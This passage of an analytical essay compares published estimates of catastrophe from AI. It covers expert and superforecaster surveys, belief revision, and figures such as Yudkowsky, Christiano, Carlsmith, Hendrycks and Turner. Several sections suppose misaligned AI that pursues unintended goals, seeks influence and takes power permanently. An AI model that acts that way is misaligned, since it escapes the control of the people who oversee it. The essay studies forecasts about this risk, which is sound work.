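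Some of this may come from wording, because people answering the Harvard question had to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". AI had also advanced a good deal in between. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which probably mattered too.

Self-selection of this kind can change a result greatly. Suppose that 800 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 200 put it at 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If a tenth of the less worried group and half of the more worried group answer a survey, the median response will be 50% and the mean 30%, even though everyone answered honestly.

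Surveys of people who work on AI risk have a similar problem even if everybody replies, because people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose that work. Their median estimates of 20–30% reflect the views of people who take the risk seriously, and are weak evidence of what an average AI expert would conclude.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute tested more directly how much the speed of AI progress matters. In May and June 2026, it gave a panel of AI experts two scenarios and asked, for each, how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

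| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the odds by about 13 for 2030 but only by about five for 2050 and 2100, probably because even slow progress leaves plenty of time for dangerous AI to arrive by the later dates.

The experts also disagreed about which deaths to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so widely involved that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe, while others counted war or disease as separate dangers. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%, so how people attribute deaths could noticeably change the 10% estimate for AI.

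Superforecasters thought smaller AI disasters were more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts had put it at 3%. The superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction therefore don't seem to come from a general belief that AI is safe.

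The difference between 2% and 10% gives a rough idea of how much beliefs about the speed of progress could change a typical expert's estimate. Going from 2% to 95% would multiply the odds by about 930, while the change from slow to rapid progress multiplies them by only 5.4. Counted in doublings, the change in speed covers about a quarter of the distance. The comparison isn't exact, because AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, but an expert who accepted the rapid scenario would still need many other reasons to reach Yudkowsky's estimate.

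## Whether the remaining gap lies in fundamental commitments

Some of those reasons may be core commitments, the beliefs that people hold fixed while they revise others. One test that can help identify them is to give two people the same auxiliary judgements and see whether they still disagree. Another is to see whether someone keeps the belief as evidence comes in, while changing their mind about other things.

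If Carlsmith adopted all six of Soares's answers, he would get Soares's 69%, and a deeper disagreement would have nothing left to explain. The first test is therefore useful only if the shared judgements are about things that events can settle fairly soon, such as when powerful AI arrives, how fast it improves and what governments do about it. Christiano and Yudkowsky now roughly agree on the first two, but Yudkowsky's odds of catastrophe from a superintelligence are still about 19 to 44 times those implied by Christiano's 30–50%.

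On the second test, a lack of evidence can look like commitment. A person may keep a belief for twenty years because nothing has happened that bears on it.

### Survival or disaster by default

People may start from opposite assumptions before they know any details. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes machine-learning researchers who assume that things will go well and that nobody needs to change course "until there's overwhelming evidence to the contrary". The post borrows a comparison Yudkowsky made in 2001. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half the expected number of drivers will turn up, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

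The engineer doesn't expect all those trucks to come, so the comparison is about how to act rather than what is likely. Two people could agree on a 20% risk and still disagree about who has to prove their case before a company trains its next model.

A default assumption about probability works differently. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 90%, so their odds differ by a factor of 81. If they see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it counts for or against catastrophe, their odds will still differ by a factor of 81. Strong evidence would still bring their percentages together. If it favoured catastrophe by 100 to 1, they would end up at about 92% and 99.9%.

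A default of this kind easily passes the first test, but it is less clear that proponents' estimates depend on one. Ord's book put the century's risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, so his one in ten for AI can't come from a general expectation of disaster. Yudkowsky does expect disaster unless people solve a long list of problems, but he bases that expectation on an argument about how training works. He also used to assume the opposite, and in a passage quoted in the post he recalls once believing that human extinction was "not allowed". He has held his current view for many years, but he reached it by giving up an assumption that had seemed beyond question.

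### How far to trust a long argument

A commenter on the same post thinks the more important difference is what they call conservative epistemology, meaning doubt that abstract arguments can establish much without direct data. In the commenter's view, the post's author trusts abstract argument more than most people do, Thorstad trusts it much less, and a lab scientist with no patience for philosophy trusts it less still. Such a scientist may give a probability of extinction in a survey, but the commenter doubts that the number reflects a settled belief.

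Different levels of trust in the same argument could explain much of the disagreement among proponents. Suppose again that catastrophe is 99% likely if Yudkowsky's argument is sound and 30% likely if it isn't. Someone who is 94% sure the argument is sound should put the risk at 95%, while someone who is 29% sure should put it at 50%. Their odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of 19, although they disagree only about how likely the argument is to be sound.

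*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes roughly the second position. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument "does not justify the level of confidence" they project, and describes how things might go well. Developers could first build AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, and then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems. This argument is also theoretical, so a person can doubt Yudkowsky's reasoning without distrusting theory in general.

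People also disagree about what makes a long argument trustworthy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is reasonable to be more sceptical of a disaster story with several controversial steps. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that people can commit the multiple-stage fallacy even when they say they are making each step conditional on the earlier ones. This dispute is about how to reason, so new facts about AI would do little to settle it, which makes it one of the better candidates for a disagreement in fundamental commitments.

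But people do revise how far they trust arguments. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says that most of a recent rise in their P(doom) came from giving more weight to their own reasoning, and only a modest part from new evidence. Carlsmith used to treat his lack of gut-level fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, but now gives it less weight. General trust in theory also can't explain the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who have both worked with theoretical arguments for years but disagree about how much this particular argument proves.

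### Which catastrophe people have in mind

Some people who take AI risk seriously mainly fear a takeover by misaligned AI. Others also expect competition, war or a gradual loss of human influence to ruin the future. Part of this difference disappears when people estimate the probability of the same event, as Christiano's breakdown showed. But people can agree on an event's probability while expecting it to happen for different reasons.

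Suppose two people both put the overall risk at 80%. The first thinks misaligned AI has a 75% chance of taking over and that, if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that something else ruins the future. The second puts those chances at 20% and 75%. If researchers solved alignment, the first person's estimate would fall to 20%, but the second's only to 75%. The two would want governments to do different things, although they would appear to agree on any public list of risk estimates.

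People can agree about dates and takeoff and still differ on this, so the difference passes the first test. It does less well on the second, because Bengio moved from worrying mostly about losing control to worrying more about dictatorship after he saw a way to build safer AI. His fears changed with his view of the technical problem, as we would expect of an auxiliary judgement rather than a fundamental commitment.

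### Whose estimates have moved

If a high estimate of the risk comes from a fundamental commitment, it should stay constant while the world changes. Some high estimates have stayed constant, but others have changed a lot.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | about 20% (2021) | above 80% (December 2023) | at least 16 times higher |
| Carlsmith | 5% (2021) | above 10% (2022) | at least twice as high |
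| Alexander | about 33% (March 2023) | 20% (2025 and 2026) | about half |
| Kokotajlo | 70% (2023) | 70% (July 2026) | none |
| Yudkowsky | above 90% (March 2023) | 99.5% (September 2025) | anything from none to 22 times higher |

Public lists give Hendrycks's two figures without his reasons, but his writing from that period suggests what they may have been. In a 2023 paper, he argued that competition would push companies and armies to hand more and more work to AI, and that something like natural selection would favour systems that were good at gaining influence. That spring, Carlsmith noted that Google had declared a "Code Red" over AI and that Microsoft's chief executive had announced that "the race starts today". Anyone who mainly feared competition had good reason to become more worried. If Hendrycks changed his estimate for this reason, it rose enormously because he revised an auxiliary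 judgement about how companies behave, without changing his core commitments.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, is a more surprising case. He proved early theorems about when AI agents would seek power, then spent years arguing that people read too much into such results and that the standard arguments for power-seeking were weak. In October 2026 he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He called this an intuitive judgement based on his experience. The month before, he had given about the same figure for an AI takeover, with no time limit. Because the two estimates are for different events, we can't tell from them whether he had become more worried in between.

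Turner told the October audience that researchers may struggle to anticipate what emerges from large training runs, and that the outcome "depends on what we do next". His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) suggests why he might expect people to do badly. He had written 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules meant to keep Google's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Senior managers insisted that Google would not sign a military deal without such limits, but it later signed one without them. He describes powerful people and institutions giving up their promises about AI ethics one after another.

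The essay explains his resignation rather than his estimate. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that he also said he left over concerns similar to Coxon's, and he could have had both reasons. If the experience made him more pessimistic, it probably changed his view of how people respond to pressure. He could put the risk at one in three for that reason and still think the old arguments that AI would seek power were weak.

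Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk has shown little measurable change. He already thought survival very unlikely when he announced "death with dignity" in April 2022. A year later, Astral Codex Ten reported his estimate as above 90%, which could mean 95% or 99.5%. Over the same years he began campaigning for a worldwide halt. His conclusion about superintelligence looks like a core commitment by the second test, because it stayed the same while his view of what to do changed.

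Some people have become less worried as AI has improved. Alexander's odds halved between 2023 and 2025. In the personal blog post *AI doom*, the writer says their P(doom) "dropped off a cliff" during what they call an explosion in AI capabilities. They credit some neglected counterarguments, so their estimate fell because arguments outweighed events, not because they found the events reassuring.

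### Being worried in advance

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith notes that people became much more worried each time a company released a better model. He asks why they weren't already worried if they had expected the better model.

He gives an example with a future model, GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each is, which is 42% (80% × 50% plus 20% × 10%). If they say 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet, they are making a mistake they could correct now.

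People can still sometimes predict which way their estimate will probably move. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so the expected change is zero. Someone can also reasonably expect to grow more worried for a time. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. The people in it think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the point where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall, and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. Similarly, a person who doubts that powerful AI will arrive should become more worried as it gets closer.

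Becoming more certain that dangerous AI will arrive can raise someone's estimate of catastrophe only as high as the risk they think it would pose if it did arrive. If Hendrycks's estimate rose from 20% to 80% purely for this reason, he must at first have thought dangerous AI had at most a 25% chance of arriving. If he thought the chance was higher than that, he must also have changed his mind about how dangerous it would be.

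Carlsmith adds that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. By this rule, Hendrycks should have given his fourfold rise at most a 25% chance beforehand. That is unlikely but not astonishing, especially since people who change their minds dramatically get more attention. It would be more suspicious if nearly everyone's estimate rose, but even then the same events could have surprised them all.

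Knowing what a person expected beforehand helps distinguish new evidence from earlier error. Carlsmith gives an unflattering example from his own thinking about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which researchers had put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. He found himself taking the theory more seriously, although a friend had predicted such experiments months earlier and he hadn't doubted the prediction.

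He thinks his 5% estimate of AI risk may have been the same kind of mistake. It implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe if advanced AI agents arrived, but he soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that. His estimate more than doubled, perhaps because of new evidence, but he says the original may simply have been wrong. If so, he writes, it is better to say "oops" than to keep an old number for consistency.

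However, the fear people expect to feel later isn't always a good guide to risk. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen much more of it. He also says that if his future self turns out to be less afraid, he should take that just as seriously.

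New evidence also cannot explain estimates that swing back and forth. A reader of the essay calculated that someone who reasons perfectly should give less than a 0.5% chance to their estimate moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The same calculation gives about one in a million for Christiano's swings between 33% and 66%. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they happen to be thinking about.

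Carlsmith's limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, and it weakens the case against Yudkowsky. Someone who puts the risk at 99.5% should give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 50%. They should therefore expect to stay near 99.5% for years, and if they do, they may be no more dogmatic than anyone else. Kokotajlo's steady 70% is harder to explain this way, because a person at 70% has plenty of room to move in both directions.

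### Core beliefs that come in degrees

A philosopher might object that Lakatos's distinction between core and auxiliary beliefs doesn't apply to probabilities. His scientists either kept Newton's laws or gave them up, but someone who thinks in probabilities revises every belief a little with each relevant piece of evidence. Only a belief held at 0% or 100% could never change, and even Yudkowsky calls 99.999% insane. On this view, calling a belief "core" just means that people feel strongly about it.

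The best reply is that the line can be a matter of degree, set by how much evidence it takes to change a belief. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling showed that ordinary probability can produce the pattern Lakatos described. Suppose a pessimist is 95% sure that present training methods almost never give an AI the intended goals and, independently, 60% sure that the next model will be strong enough for this to show. If both beliefs are true, the model will misbehave. Suppose it behaves well instead, and that this result is equally likely in each of the three cases where at least one belief is false. The pessimist's confidence in the first belief then falls only from 95% to 88%, while their confidence in the second falls from 60% to 7%, so they conclude that the model was too weak to be a fair test.

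The pessimist's reasoning is legitimate so far, but they can't keep doing this forever. If the same thing happened with three more models, and each time the pessimist had been 60% sure beforehand that the model was strong enough, their confidence in the first belief would fall to 75%, then 55%, then 33%. Someone who stayed at 95% throughout would have to explain why each test counted for less than they had said it would.

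How much evidence it takes to change someone's mind depends both on how confident they are and on how strongly they think each result counts against their view. Someone who is 95% sure, which is odds of 19 to 1, needs three independent results to reach even odds if each is three times as likely on the opposing view, but twelve if each is only 1.3 times as likely. Two people who are both 95% sure of a belief may therefore differ greatly in how firmly they hold it. A "core commitment" can then be defined as a belief that would take a lot of evidence to change, though there is no natural cut-off. The same belief could be a core commitment for Yudkowsky and an auxiliary judgement for Irving.

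### One core or several

Proponents arguably share a single core view. They accept that AI could become much more capable than people, that training can produce goals nobody intended, and that such an AI might take power permanently. They also revise their estimates in response to ordinary events. Christiano, Carlsmith and Hendrycks all became more worried within a few years, and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate said that a solution to alignment would largely reassure them. Moderate differences over several auxiliary judgements can multiply into a factor of 19, which is enough to explain most of the spread without any deeper disagreement.

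The case that people hold different fundamental commitments rests on the disagreement that remains when they agree about events. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find predictions on which they differed, and Yudkowsky and Wentworth couldn't agree on what their main disagreement was. A dispute about facts should be easier to locate. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people by whether they think external controls on AI can be enough, rather than by their estimates alone. Its four groups range from people who think such controls suffice to people who think alignment is unsolvable. This comes closer to sorting people by fundamental commitment than any ranking of percentages does. But two of the groups are "solvable with effort" and "external control inadequate",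 and a person might move from one to the other after a few good or bad years of research.

The single-core account is more convincing for estimates between a few percent and about 70%, because people in that range keep becoming more or less worried in response to news. Near certainty, however, requires a belief that good results from weaker systems provide little evidence about a superintelligence, and that belief also determines how much any such result can count against it. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Someone who followed that rule could become more pessimistic after every bad result but never less pessimistic after a good one. Yudkowsky doesn't have to follow it, but if he treats both kinds of result as weak evidence, his near certainty has to rest almost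 entirely on the theoretical argument, and Christiano thinks he is overconfident about that argument.
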